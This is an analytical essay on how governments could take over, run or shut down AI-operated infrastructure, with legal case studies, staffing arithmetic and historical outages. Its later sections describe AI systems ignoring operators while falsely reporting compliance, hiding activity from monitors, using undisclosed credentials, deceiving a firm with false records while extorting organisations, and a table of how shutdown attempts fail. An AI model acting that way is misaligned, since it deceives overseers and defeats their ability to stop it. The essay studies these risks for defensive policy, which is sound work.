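British Steel also depended on foreign countries, since its ore came by sea and its owner was in China. But ore is sold on a world market, so the government could buy another cargo if one was canceled. Nexperia could not replace its packaging plant as quickly. British Steel's owner could refuse to buy ore, but it had nothing in China that the furnaces needed. If the works had relied on an AI service hosted in China, ministers might have controlled the whole site and still been unable to run it.

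The 2025 Act covers only equipment in England, and British Steel also has operations in Northern Ireland. This territorial limit did not matter much, because the furnaces and most of the staff were at Scunthorpe. A threat to prosecute Jingye's executives in China would have been hard to carry out, but the government did not need their help once it had the works, the workers and the accounts.

The customers' preparations also differed. Network Rail had known about British Steel's troubles for years and had stockpiled about a year's supply of rail before the government stepped in, so it could have kept laying track for months if the furnaces had shut down. Honda, by contrast, had to stop building some of its cars.

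## Entering and operating a company's computer systems

Under Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, which Parliament has amended several times, the national government can send technicians into a private company's computer system to copy, change or delete what they find there. The technicians would come from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps defend Australian networks against hackers. This power comes closer to letting a state take over software than the British government's control of British Steel did. Ministers could sign British Steel's contracts, but its employees still worked the equipment.

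The idea first appeared in the Department of Home Affairs' consultation paper *Protecting Critical Infrastructure and Systems of National Significance* (2020), which called it "Cyber assistance for entities." Parliament added the powers to the Act in 2021. They have three levels: orders to give information, orders to act, and requests that ASD intervene in the system itself.

### When a minister can use the powers

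The Act covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, communications, transport and data storage. Before authorizing any of the three levels, the Minister for Home Affairs must be satisfied that:

1. An incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
2. It has affected, or is likely to affect, the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical infrastructure asset.
3. There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
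4. No existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

The third condition does not apply if the incident relates to a national emergency that the government has formally declared.

The minister must make the decision personally, after an application from the Secretary, the department's most senior official. Both can act orally if writing would take too long, but they must make a written record within 48 hours. An authorization lasts for up to 20 days, and the minister must revoke it sooner if the response no longer requires it. The minister can issue another as soon as one expires, after considering how many there have already been.

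### Orders to give information

Suppose intruders enter the control system of a company that distributes a large city's electricity, and circuit breakers start opening without instruction from staff. At the first level, the Secretary can order the company to hand over information that may help the government decide whether to use its other powers. This might include a diagram of the network and a list of the accounts the intruders have used.

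The order must be proportionate and technically feasible. The company must answer as fully as it can, even if the answers incriminate it, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers in a criminal case against it.

The maximum penalty for refusing is 150 penalty units, the unit Australian law uses to set fines. That is about A$55,000 at the rate used in *Will you be caught by an expanded SOCI for a new era* (2026), a summary of proposed changes to the Act by the law firm Maddocks. Courts can generally fine a company up to five times as much, or A$273,000, which a large electricity company could easily afford.

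### Orders to act

At the second level, the Secretary can order a company to do or stop doing something. For example, the electricity company might have to disconnect its control system from the internet. The minister must approve the exact direction, after finding that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The direction must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.

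The company receives a draft and has 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. This is much faster than the Act's ordinary power of direction, which normally requires 28 days' notice, an attempt to negotiate and an adverse security assessment of the company.

Disobeying an emergency direction is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. A company that took all reasonable steps to comply has a defense. If it complies in good faith, nobody can sue it for damages as a result, and the same protection covers its contractors and other companies in its group. Without this protection, a company might hesitate to disconnect a system that its customers were paying for.

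Amendments in 2024 extended the first two levels to serious incidents of any kind, including floods and equipment faults. The third level still applies only to cyber security incidents.

### Intervention by the Australian Signals Directorate

Before ASD can intervene, the minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. The minister must also find that an order to act would not be a practical and effective response, and that the companies responsible for the asset, taken together, are unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. The tests of necessity, proportionality and technical feasibility apply again.

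The minister's authorization must specify what ASD will do. It can include any of the following:

- entering a computer, modifying it or altering how it functions
- copying, restoring, altering or deleting data and programs
- installing software needed to analyze the system
- connecting computers to the network or disconnecting them
- taking computers away from the premises

ASD cannot attack the people responsible for the incident, intercept communications or use force against anyone. Its staff can require the company to let them into its premises, though not into a home, and to provide specified information or assistance, presumably including passwords. If the company refuses entry, police can help by using reasonable force against property, such as breaking down a server room door, but this would not give ASD the password to an encrypted disk.

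When the work is finished, ASD must return any computers it took and disconnect any it added. Within three months it must report to the home affairs and defence ministers on what it did and how well that worked. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies, receives a copy of the authorization within 48 hours.

No judge has to approve the intervention. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, companies also cannot challenge these decisions under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a common route for contesting government decisions. The constitution preserves a company's right to ask the High Court whether the minister acted lawfully, but ASD might finish the intervention before the court ruled.

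### Use of the powers so far

The government does not appear to have used any of the three levels by late 2026. The Department of Home Affairs' *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) records no use in the year to June 2025. Companies reported 129 cyber incidents that year, but only two significantly affected the availability of an asset. In December 2025, a submission from Global Shield Australia, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, described the powers as still "untested" (*Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, 2025).

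An emergency power can be useful even if the government never uses it, because companies may cooperate to avoid it. But without a real case, nobody can say how long ASD would take to understand an unfamiliar network. Global Shield Australia wanted the department to rehearse using these powers with companies and to publish guidance on what would trigger them. Its submission also quoted industry bodies that had asked for more clarity, including the Water Services Association, which asked in 2020 what role a company would have while the government intervened in its system.

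### The objection that outsiders lack knowledge

Microsoft and other technology companies objected to the third level while Parliament was considering the bill. Their main concern was that government technicians unfamiliar with a network could damage it or make an incident worse. They also argued that a company already has every reason to restore its own service.

At the electricity company, for example, ASD's technicians might disconnect an old computer because the intruders had used it. Only the company's engineers might know that repair crews also used it to check which power lines were live.

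The government replies that it would rarely intervene. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, the part of the department that administers the Act, calls intervention a measure "of absolute last resort" in its *Government Assistance*. The Act supports this claim by requiring three ministers to agree and the home affairs minister to consider how the work would affect the asset. The company also normally has a day to warn the government about computers like the one in the example.

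These conditions address the worry that ASD would intervene too often, but not the worry that it would lack the knowledge to intervene well. They may even make that second problem worse, because ASD would step in only when the company was unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. Its engineers might then refuse to explain their system, or might not understand what had gone wrong.

The government's powers to prepare for incidents are a better answer. The minister can declare an asset to be a "system of national significance," and there were more than 220 by June 2025. The Secretary can then require the operator to write an incident response plan, take part in exercises, undergo a vulnerability assessment, and report regularly on how its computers are working. If the operator cannot produce these reports, the Secretary can make it install software that sends the information to ASD.

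By June 2025 the department had required 84 operators to prepare plans and hold exercises. Its annual report lists no use of the other two requirements, which would give ASD the most information about a particular system.

It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. The Act protects ASD's staff, and any company that helps them in good faith, from lawsuits over an intervention, so a factory that lost power because of an error might struggle to find anyone to sue. During a later round of amendments, Ai Group, an employers' association, asked how following government directions would affect companies' liability and insurance.

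### AI systems and the definition of a cyber incident

The third level might not cover an AI system that malfunctions without any intruder, because the Act defines a cyber security incident in terms of unauthorized access, modification or impairment. Suppose the electricity company installed an AI system to control its circuit breakers, and the system started opening them for no good reason, using credentials the company gave it. Government lawyers could argue that the company never authorized those particular actions, but the minister would be taking a legal risk by relying on that argument. The Secretary could still order the company to disconnect the system, because the second level covers incidents of any kind.

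Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) reported that the Act did not explicitly address AI risks, and recommended powers to intervene earlier. The government accepted her recommendations in principle. In July, the Department of Home Affairs proposed a new definition of a cyber security incident in *Security of Critical Infrastructure* (2026). According to HWL Ebsworth's *Under lock and SOCI*, the definition would expressly include incidents involving automated systems, software agents and AI.

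The department also proposed new duties for a "relevant operator," an outside firm with material practical control over critical infrastructure. Maddocks gives managed service providers and platform administrators as examples. Such a firm would have to cooperate with the company's risk management and tell the company about anything that materially affected the asset. These duties would suit a company whose software supplier understands its network better than its own staff do.

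None of this was law when consultation closed on 31 July 2026, so an official should check the current definition before planning an intervention. Even under the proposed definition, ASD would have no practical way to inspect or repair the AI model without the developer's help if it ran on the developer's servers abroad, though ASD could cut the connection in Australia.

### FBI operations on private machines

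The FBI has deleted hackers' programs from hundreds of private servers without asking the owners first. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organizations run on their own servers, and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return later. Many owners removed these, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them. The Justice Department announced in April that a federal court in Texas had let the FBI delete them.

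The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. The FBI did not repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malicious software, so the owners still had to do both.

In January 2024, the Justice Department announced a similar operation on hundreds of routers in homes and small offices. Hackers working for the Chinese government had been using them to disguise attacks on American infrastructure. With a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malicious software and blocked the routers from reconnecting to the hackers' network. The block was temporary, and an owner could undo it by restarting the router.

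The legal basis in both cases was a search warrant, not an emergency power. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can authorize investigators to search computers remotely and seize or copy information on them. Since 2016, a single warrant has been able to cover hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but it can do so after the search.

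An independent judge reviews the plan before issuing a warrant, a protection that the Australian law does not give owners. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime and does not let the FBI take over the owner's business. British ministers who wanted similar access in an emergency would probably have to write it into emergency regulations.

The technology companies' objection is much weaker against operations like these. The FBI knew which files to remove and tested its commands on the same models of router before using them. It did not need to know what an organization used its email for, and it could easily check whether a file had been removed.

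### From a single change to a running service

Operating a service requires far more decisions. If the electricity company's software adjusts the network every five minutes, it makes 288 adjustments a day, or 5,760 during a 20-day authorization. Each depends on current electricity use, line repairs and weather, so nobody could write them all down in advance.

Australia's law is poorly suited to this kind of work. The Secretary's request to ASD must be identical to the one in the minister's authorization. A minister could authorize ASD to disconnect a control server, delete the intruders' software and restore a clean copy. An instruction simply to "run the network" would be much harder to defend, because the Act requires the request to specify acts from a list of computer tasks. The company would also remain responsible for its business, since none of these powers transfers its management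 to the government.

ASD's expertise is in computer security, not in balancing an electricity network, so the power is most useful when its technicians can remove a fault and hand the system back to engineers who know how to operate it. If ASD disconnected the AI system from the circuit breakers at 3 a.m., someone at the company would have to be ready to make the next adjustment five minutes later.

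## Running AI-operated infrastructure after a takeover

A government that takes over AI-operated infrastructure becomes responsible for decisions that software has been making continuously. Officials can keep the software running, find people to do its work, or accept a poorer service. Their choice depends on what they can obtain in the first few hours, and a legal order provides only some of what they need.

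### What officials need in the first hours

A grid company might use an electricity control center, for example, to open and close circuit breakers across a region. If the government serves its takeover order at midnight, it needs six things by morning.

| Need | What a legal order delivers by itself | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The right to enter | A list of every site, and police if someone locks the door |
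| Staff | At most, a duty to obey | People who come to work and cooperate |
| System access | At most, a duty to hand over credentials | Someone who has them, and proof that they work |
| The vendor's service | A duty to supply, if the country's courts can reach the vendor | A willing vendor, or a local copy of the software and model weights |
| Sensor data it can trust | Nothing | Readings that do not pass through the AI system |
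| Manual fallback | Nothing | Trained people and controls they can work by hand |

Of everything the government needs to run the infrastructure, a takeover order comes closest to securing the sites. Officials may still miss a backup control room in another town or a rented data center where the AI model runs.

Officials should talk to the staff before anyone else, because employees know the passwords and where to find the manual controls. Under some statutes, people who disobey can go to prison, but a frightened engineer may do exactly what an official asks and volunteer nothing. William McAdoo got more cooperation from railroad workers in 1918 by raising their pay.

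Officials need working credentials and need to cancel those of anyone they have removed. Canceling accounts in a hurry is risky because programs use accounts too. An engineer who deletes an unfamiliar account may cut off many substations.

Software that seems to run in the building may still depend on the vendor's service, which is easy to overlook. The model may run on the vendor's servers, or the installed program may check its license with the vendor every day and stop if it gets no response.

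Controllers monitor the grid on screens, so a fault or an intruder can make an open breaker look closed. A quick test is to send people to a few substations to read the meters and compare the readings by phone with what the screens show.

### A control center with 25 controllers

In a hypothetical control center with invented figures, an AI system makes 400 switching decisions an hour, such as opening a breaker so that workers can repair a line. A person can make 12 an hour, so doing all the work by hand would take 34 people at a time (400 ÷ 12 = 33.3). The center would need five crews, or 170 people, to cover all 168 hours of the week and allow for leave, illness and training.

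The company has 25 controllers, which puts five on each shift. The share of the work they can do is:

(people on shift × decisions per person per hour) ÷ decisions needed per hour

(5 × 12) ÷ 400 = 60 ÷ 400 = 15%

With only 15% of the decisions made, the number of homes that kept their power would depend on conditions on the grid. An analyst at SANS, a cybersecurity training and research institute, had seen many grid control systems fail without causing any outage, because a grid goes on delivering power until something changes its state. Sixty well-chosen decisions an hour might therefore be enough on a quiet night, but on a stormy afternoon the other 340 could include the ones that prevent a blackout.

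### If the AI accepts the new operator

In the best case, the company hands over its administrator credentials and the software accepts instructions from the government's controller as it did from the company's. The system keeps making its 400 decisions an hour, and officials can change what it does, such as having it reconnect hospitals first. They could check that it follows their instructions by having it do something harmless, such as switching a spare line, while someone at the substation watches the breaker.

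The 25 controllers now supervise the AI. If checking a decision takes two minutes, five people can check 150 of the 400 decisions made each hour, or 38%. The government has to accept the other 250 unchecked, as the company did.

A government that holds the credentials for an AI-operated system comes close to effective control of it. But the software accepts commands from anyone who has those credentials, so the government's control depends on keeping them secure. If the vendor can still send updates, it can also change how the system behaves.

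### If a foreign vendor withdraws its service

Now suppose the model runs on a vendor's servers abroad, and the vendor cuts the connection because its own government tells it to, because it fears being sued, or because it sides with the former owner. The government controls the staff, the building and the grid, but without the model the controllers can do only 15% of the work. A court order might not help much, as the dispute over Nexperia's Chinese plant showed.

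Borrowing 50 qualified controllers from neighboring companies would bring the total to 75. Each shift of 15 could make 180 decisions an hour, or 45% of those required. The government would still need 95 more controllers, and there may not be that many more qualified people.

A copy of the model weights inside the country would help far more. If engineers needed two days to get it running, the center would miss 340 decisions an hour for 48 hours, or 16,320 in all, and then return to full capacity. The copy would work only with suitable hardware and the software that connects the model to the grid, so the company would have to test it before any emergency. It would also gradually become outdated as the grid changed.

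### If the AI does not follow instructions

In the third case, the software ignores the new operator's commands, or reports that it has carried them out but continues as before. The cause could be a fault, an intruder or a loss of control.

If the system stays connected, the controllers have to undo its mistakes. Suppose it makes 400 decisions an hour, and the controllers can spot every harmful one and reverse it in five minutes, which lets them handle 60 an hour between them. If one decision in ten is harmful, they must reverse 40 an hour, which leaves time for 20 decisions of their own. If one in five is harmful, they must reverse 80, so they fall 20 further behind every hour. They can keep up only if no more than 15% of the decisions are harmful, which is also the share of the system's work they could do without it.

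Once officials have disconnected the software, which can be hard, the controllers can again make at most 60 decisions an hour. They may make fewer because they can no longer trust their screens. If they have to confirm each reading by phone and manage only six decisions an hour each, the share falls to 7.5%.

*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, advises companies to plan for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them. The advice concerns intruders, but it applies equally well to a misbehaving AI system.

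### How the result changes with the assumptions

The 15% figure depends on four numbers, and officials can influence most of them.

| Change | On shift | Decisions made per hour | Decisions needed per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60 | 400 | 15% |
| Ten controllers stay away | 3 | 36 | 400 | 9% |
| A storm doubles the work | 5 | 60 | 800 | 7.5% |
| Better tools allow 20 decisions each | 5 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
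| 25 retired controllers return | 10 | 120 | 400 | 30% |
| Two crews of 12 work 12-hour shifts | 12 | 144 | 400 | 36% |
| Only 100 decisions an hour are essential | 5 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 100 essential decisions and better tools | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Twelve-hour shifts would help immediately, but each person would work 84 hours a week, which few could keep up for long. Hiring is slow, so the quickest large gain comes from reducing the work. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) recommends a mode of "conservative operations", in which a company stops making unnecessary changes. A grid company could, for example, postpone maintenance and stop rearranging lines just to save money.

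Nobody would know how many of the 400 decisions were essential until someone tried operating without the others. A company could find out by having its controllers run part of the grid by hand for a few hours on a quiet night, with the software on standby. A government that may have to take over the center should ask for the results.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The best evidence on replacing many operators at short notice comes from the 1981 strike by US air traffic controllers. On 3 August, about 11,400 of the country's 17,272 controllers walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. President Ronald Reagan dismissed those who refused to return.

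At the start of the strike, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed it had about half its normal capacity. A guest on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Traffic Controllers Strike* thought this figure was more or less arbitrary, because nobody yet knew how many people were working. The safety board later put capacity at 75% to 83% of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike, and concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures to keep the system going.

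*More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the air traffic controllers' strike, counts about 5,900 people working in the towers and radar centers: 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike, and 900 military controllers. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that the military had a pool of 10,000 controllers, up to 700 of whom could move to civilian work with very little effect on military flying. Military controllers had to study civilian procedures before starting shifts.

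Capacity therefore fell much less than staffing, but rebuilding the workforce took years. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the number of fully qualified controllers had dropped from 13,200 to about 3,400. By September 1985, four years after the strike, it had recovered to about 8,300, or 63% of the original number. The shortage varied widely by facility. The four airport terminals serving northern New Jersey had nearly as many controllers as before the strike, while the New York Center, which also handled the area's traffic, had 48% fewer. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) reported that 66% of controllers were fully qualified, against a target of 75%.

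The FAA had advantages that the hypothetical control center lacks. Its supervisors knew the work, the military trained people to do something similar, and airlines could cancel flights. No military has 10,000 people who know how to operate one company's grid. The FAA also kept its computers, whereas the control center would have lost the system that made the decisions.

### The attack on the Ukrainian grid in 2015

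On 23 December 2015, intruders used stolen credentials to take remote control of equipment at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. For a short time, they had effective control of the equipment without any legal right to it. They also wiped computers, destroyed devices that linked substations to the control rooms, and flooded one company's call center with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

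The companies sent crews to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode, and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, every customer had power again within three to six hours. The attack affected only a tiny share of Ukraine's customers.

Repairing the control systems took much longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) reports that the companies were still operating substations manually more than two months later. They could do so because they had kept the crews and the manual controls. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

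The crews' task was also simple because they knew which breakers the attackers had opened and that most should be closed. In the control center hypothetical, crews at the substations would still need someone to tell them what to do next.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

The Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro lost most of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes staff working with pen and paper in 40 countries. Briggs was writing for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

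Most factories were not directly connected to that network, so their machines could keep going, but without order books workers did not know what to make. They searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium carried on almost normally because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday.

The worst-hit business area was Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminum into parts. Its output was about half of normal two or three days after the attack, according to HARBOR Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019). After a week, three of its four units had reached 70–80%, but the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill (Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019)). Two days later, the three units were at 80–85% and Building Systems was at 40–50% (Hydro's *Update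 on cyber attack March 28* (2019)). By 5 April, Hydro reported about 90% for the three units and about 75% for Building Systems.

The rest of the company produced close to normal amounts, but only through laborious manual procedures, according to Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). Most of Hydro worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Briggs put the cost at close to $71 million, and the company later documented losses of more than 800 million kroner.

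A government that takes over automated infrastructure may find that the current staff have never run it by hand. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, recalls that this was true of some of the company's machines. Retired workers came back to help after the ransomware attack. Molland thinks the headlines about pensioners saving Hydro went too far, but he concluded that the company had automated away "a few too many buttons" and should restore some manual controls.

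Retirees can fill this gap only for a limited time after a company automates. Norway's hydropower rules offer more lasting protection. They require plants to keep their computer systems separate from the company's main network, and Hydro's plants escaped the attack.

All three organizations recovered much of their output within hours or weeks because they could still find people who knew the work. None of them had handed routine decisions to AI, so a government should probably expect worse results at a facility that relies on AI for those decisions.

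### The case that states keep command

One side in the dispute over title and control holds that a state can command AI-operated infrastructure because it can use force and law to control the buildings, electricity and staff that the AI needs. The state can also pay the bills, or cut the owner off from the company's money, as British ministers did at British Steel. On this view, the few engineers who maintain the system would probably cooperate, because they have homes and families and most want to keep their jobs.

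On this view, automation makes a takeover easier. Coal miners in 1943 and steelworkers in 1952 went on strike while the government held their workplaces. An obedient AI system does not strike, resign or demand higher pay. If it accepts the new operator's credentials, the government controls all 400 decisions from the first hour. After the controllers' strike, by contrast, the FAA lost at least 17% of its capacity and was still short of controllers four years later. A state that obtains the AI system's weights can also run a second copy.

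A small staff also makes infrastructure easier to run after a takeover. McAdoo had to win over about 1.7 million railroad workers, while a government that needs only 25 people can quickly offer each of them a generous contract.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the main source for the other side, concedes part of this. It observes that AI systems appeal to governments because, unlike human officials, they do not build up power of their own or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But it limits this claim to systems that people have "successfully controlled."

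The argument is weakest on that condition. A government can use force, money and control of the electricity supply to make a vendor cooperate or to shut a system down, but it can't use them to make switching decisions. Threatening to cut power to its own grid's control system would mostly threaten its own citizens. Each person also matters more when the staff is small. If eight of the 25 controllers know how to reconfigure the software and all eight leave, paying the other 17 more will not bring that knowledge back.

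### The case that dependence empties authority

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over states and economies without any sudden seizure of power by AI. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even basic functions such as tax collection rely mostly on voluntary compliance. If AI systems take over the work citizens do, laws and elections could remain in place but lose their force, because governments would no longer depend on their citizens.

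They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to replace, so human expertise can decline before automation is complete. Hydro's missing buttons are a small example.

In the resulting state, humans would hold sovereignty "nominally," much as the US government nominally ran Montgomery Ward after seizing it. Ministers would still sign laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Oversight boards would still meet, but they might need one AI system to check another's decisions.

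The argument is about whole societies, but it applies closely to a takeover. Suppose the minister who seized the hypothetical control center dislikes how the AI distributes power cuts. She has the legal right to overrule it, but her staff can replace only 15% of its work. If the vendor threatens to withdraw the service if she changes the settings, she will probably back down. With a fallback that covered 60%, she could change them despite the threat.

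The minister would face opposition from customers whose heating relied on the software, as well as from its vendor. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a meeting with British officials, points out that people who depend on a system have a reason to resist its removal.

A government could also lose its financial leverage over AI companies. It can buy their cooperation while they need its contracts, but if they came to supply a large part of its tax revenue, it would have more to lose from a dispute than they would. They could also use their wealth to lobby against seizure laws, much as the tobacco industry shaped policy and public attitudes for decades.

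There are good replies to this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Kasirzadeh, notes that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An emergency would interrupt that progress. A long blackout might persuade a government to pay for 170 controllers, just as the ransomware attack persuaded Hydro to value its old controls again. Governments can also act before an emergency, as Norway has with its rules for hydropower.

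Another objection is that the paper mainly explains how citizens could lose influence over the state, not how the state could lose command of a power grid. A government that no longer needed its citizens might still have firm command of its infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues describe both outcomes, since they also warn of states that use AI to suppress protest before it starts.

The first side has the stronger argument for now, because people still make most of the important decisions in electricity control rooms and could keep making them under a new authority. That argument weakens each time a controller leaves and the company does not hire a replacement. The two sides agree more than they appear to about the best case, in which the AI accepts its new operator. They disagree about how often that would happen, and nobody has yet tried a takeover that would test it.

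### Staff refusal as a check on the state

A government that can run infrastructure without human staff also avoids the risk that staff will refuse its orders. This is useful when an order is lawful and sensible, but dangerous when, for example, a president wants to cut off phone service in cities that voted against him.

Carrying out such an order by hand at the hypothetical control center would involve up to 34 people on a shift, any of whom could refuse, work slowly or call a journalist. With an obedient AI system, one official with a password might be able to carry it out alone.

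*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, starts from the same observation, that even dictators have always needed other people to staff their armies and governments. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy. Its warning covers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks, not only software that switches power lines. But control of the grid and the phone network would help anyone attempting a coup, and emergency powers could make the attempt look legal.

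Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. The government cannot treat them or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. The same reasoning applies to the engineers who run infrastructure, although they have less practice at refusing orders than unions do.

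A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that trying to seize power with AI could make it very easy for a misaligned AI system to take power for itself. Whoever makes the attempt has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. This is speculative, but the logic is sound, because a ruler who dismisses everyone who could refuse his orders also loses the people who could take over from the software.

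Refusing government orders is not always admirable. Sewell Avery of Montgomery Ward defied the government because he hated unions, and the air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 wanted better pay and conditions. Many officials have also carried out terrible orders without complaint. Staff can obstruct a good government as easily as a bad one, and an official trying to keep the water running may be glad to have a system that does what he tells it.

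Legislators could try to replace this check. A statute could require two people from separate institutions, such as a minister and a judge, to approve any instruction that cuts off a whole town. It could also require the government to send a copy of every instruction to a parliamentary committee within hours. Developers might train AI systems to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but governments may not accept that, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Such a system might also refuse a lawful order by mistake, which would leave the government with five controllers and only 15% of the work done.

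Keeping enough trained people would help with both problems, because they could run the grid if the software failed and could refuse to turn it against a city. But employing 170 controllers where 25 would do looks wasteful on most days, and no company will pay for the extra staff unless a regulator requires it or the government contributes.

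## Stopping an AI system by government order

A government that lacks the people to run an AI-operated facility may still be able to stop the AI, because officials can unplug a server without understanding the AI's decisions. But they have to find and gain control of every server the system is using, and cope with the loss of the service. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system fast enough.

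### Why stopping differs from running

Partial success is often good enough for a government that wants to keep a service going, but it may be worthless to one that wants to stop a system. Suppose an AI model runs at 20 sites, and officials have a 90% chance of gaining control of each. On average they will control 18, which should keep most of the service running. If a single remaining site is enough to keep the model going, they need all 20, and their chance of getting them is:

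0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Even with a 99% chance of success at each site, they would fail almost one time in five. This calculation treats the sites as independent, but real sites are not, because one court order might cover several and one hostile owner might control several others.

Powerful AI systems already run on many machines. Companies can turn off individual servers, but there is "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Most faulty systems would still be easy to stop, because their owners know where the software runs and want to help.

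Stopping a hosted model ends the service for everyone who uses it. If the same model schedules a port's cranes and answers a hospital's phones, an official who shuts it down because of a fault at the port will cut off the hospital too. Suspending the port's account would do less damage if the fault is limited to that account. If the model runs something essential, the official needs a manual fallback ready before giving the order.

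### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues consider only American authorities and the facilities where companies run leading AI models for actual use. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have trained it. The paper leaves out international coordination and safeguards built into the models.

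Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by the research institute RAND. That definition excludes criminal misuse of an AI tool and an ordinary software fault at a waterworks, because in those cases the government can find an owner and give them an order.

They describe six responses, starting with the most precise and least costly.

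| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
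| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center operators | They miss one connection |
| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

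Officials would need the sixth step only if the others failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act. An AI system might have used the developer's own monitoring and credentials against the developer. The people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or pressuring people, so it would be a mistake to treat several failures at once as a coincidence.

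Their evidence for this is uneven. They report signs that agents may be able to avoid monitoring during tests, and agents have already used credentials their operators did not know about. Those findings concern the first two steps. An AI system would need to be considerably more capable to also defeat a data center operator and several internet carriers.

### An agent in a leased data center

In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the AI agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, which several companies share. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

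The developer of the original model cannot shut the agent down, because its license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the servers. The firm could try to cancel the agent's credentials, but nobody has a complete list of them.

The data center operator is probably the best contact for an official. It should know which equipment the firm is using and may be able to switch it off without affecting other tenants. But its contract probably requires it to keep the equipment running, and its only evidence would be a stranger's claim that a customer's software is dangerous, so a cautious operator would ask for a court order.

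Colgan and colleagues chose this example because they think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They reason that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilization.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

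Backup power is the most obvious problem with stopping an AI system by cutting off its electricity. In February 2025, about 40 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power at once after a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. The Energy Department has treated data centers' ability to switch to backup power as a resource in its emergency orders to grid operators.

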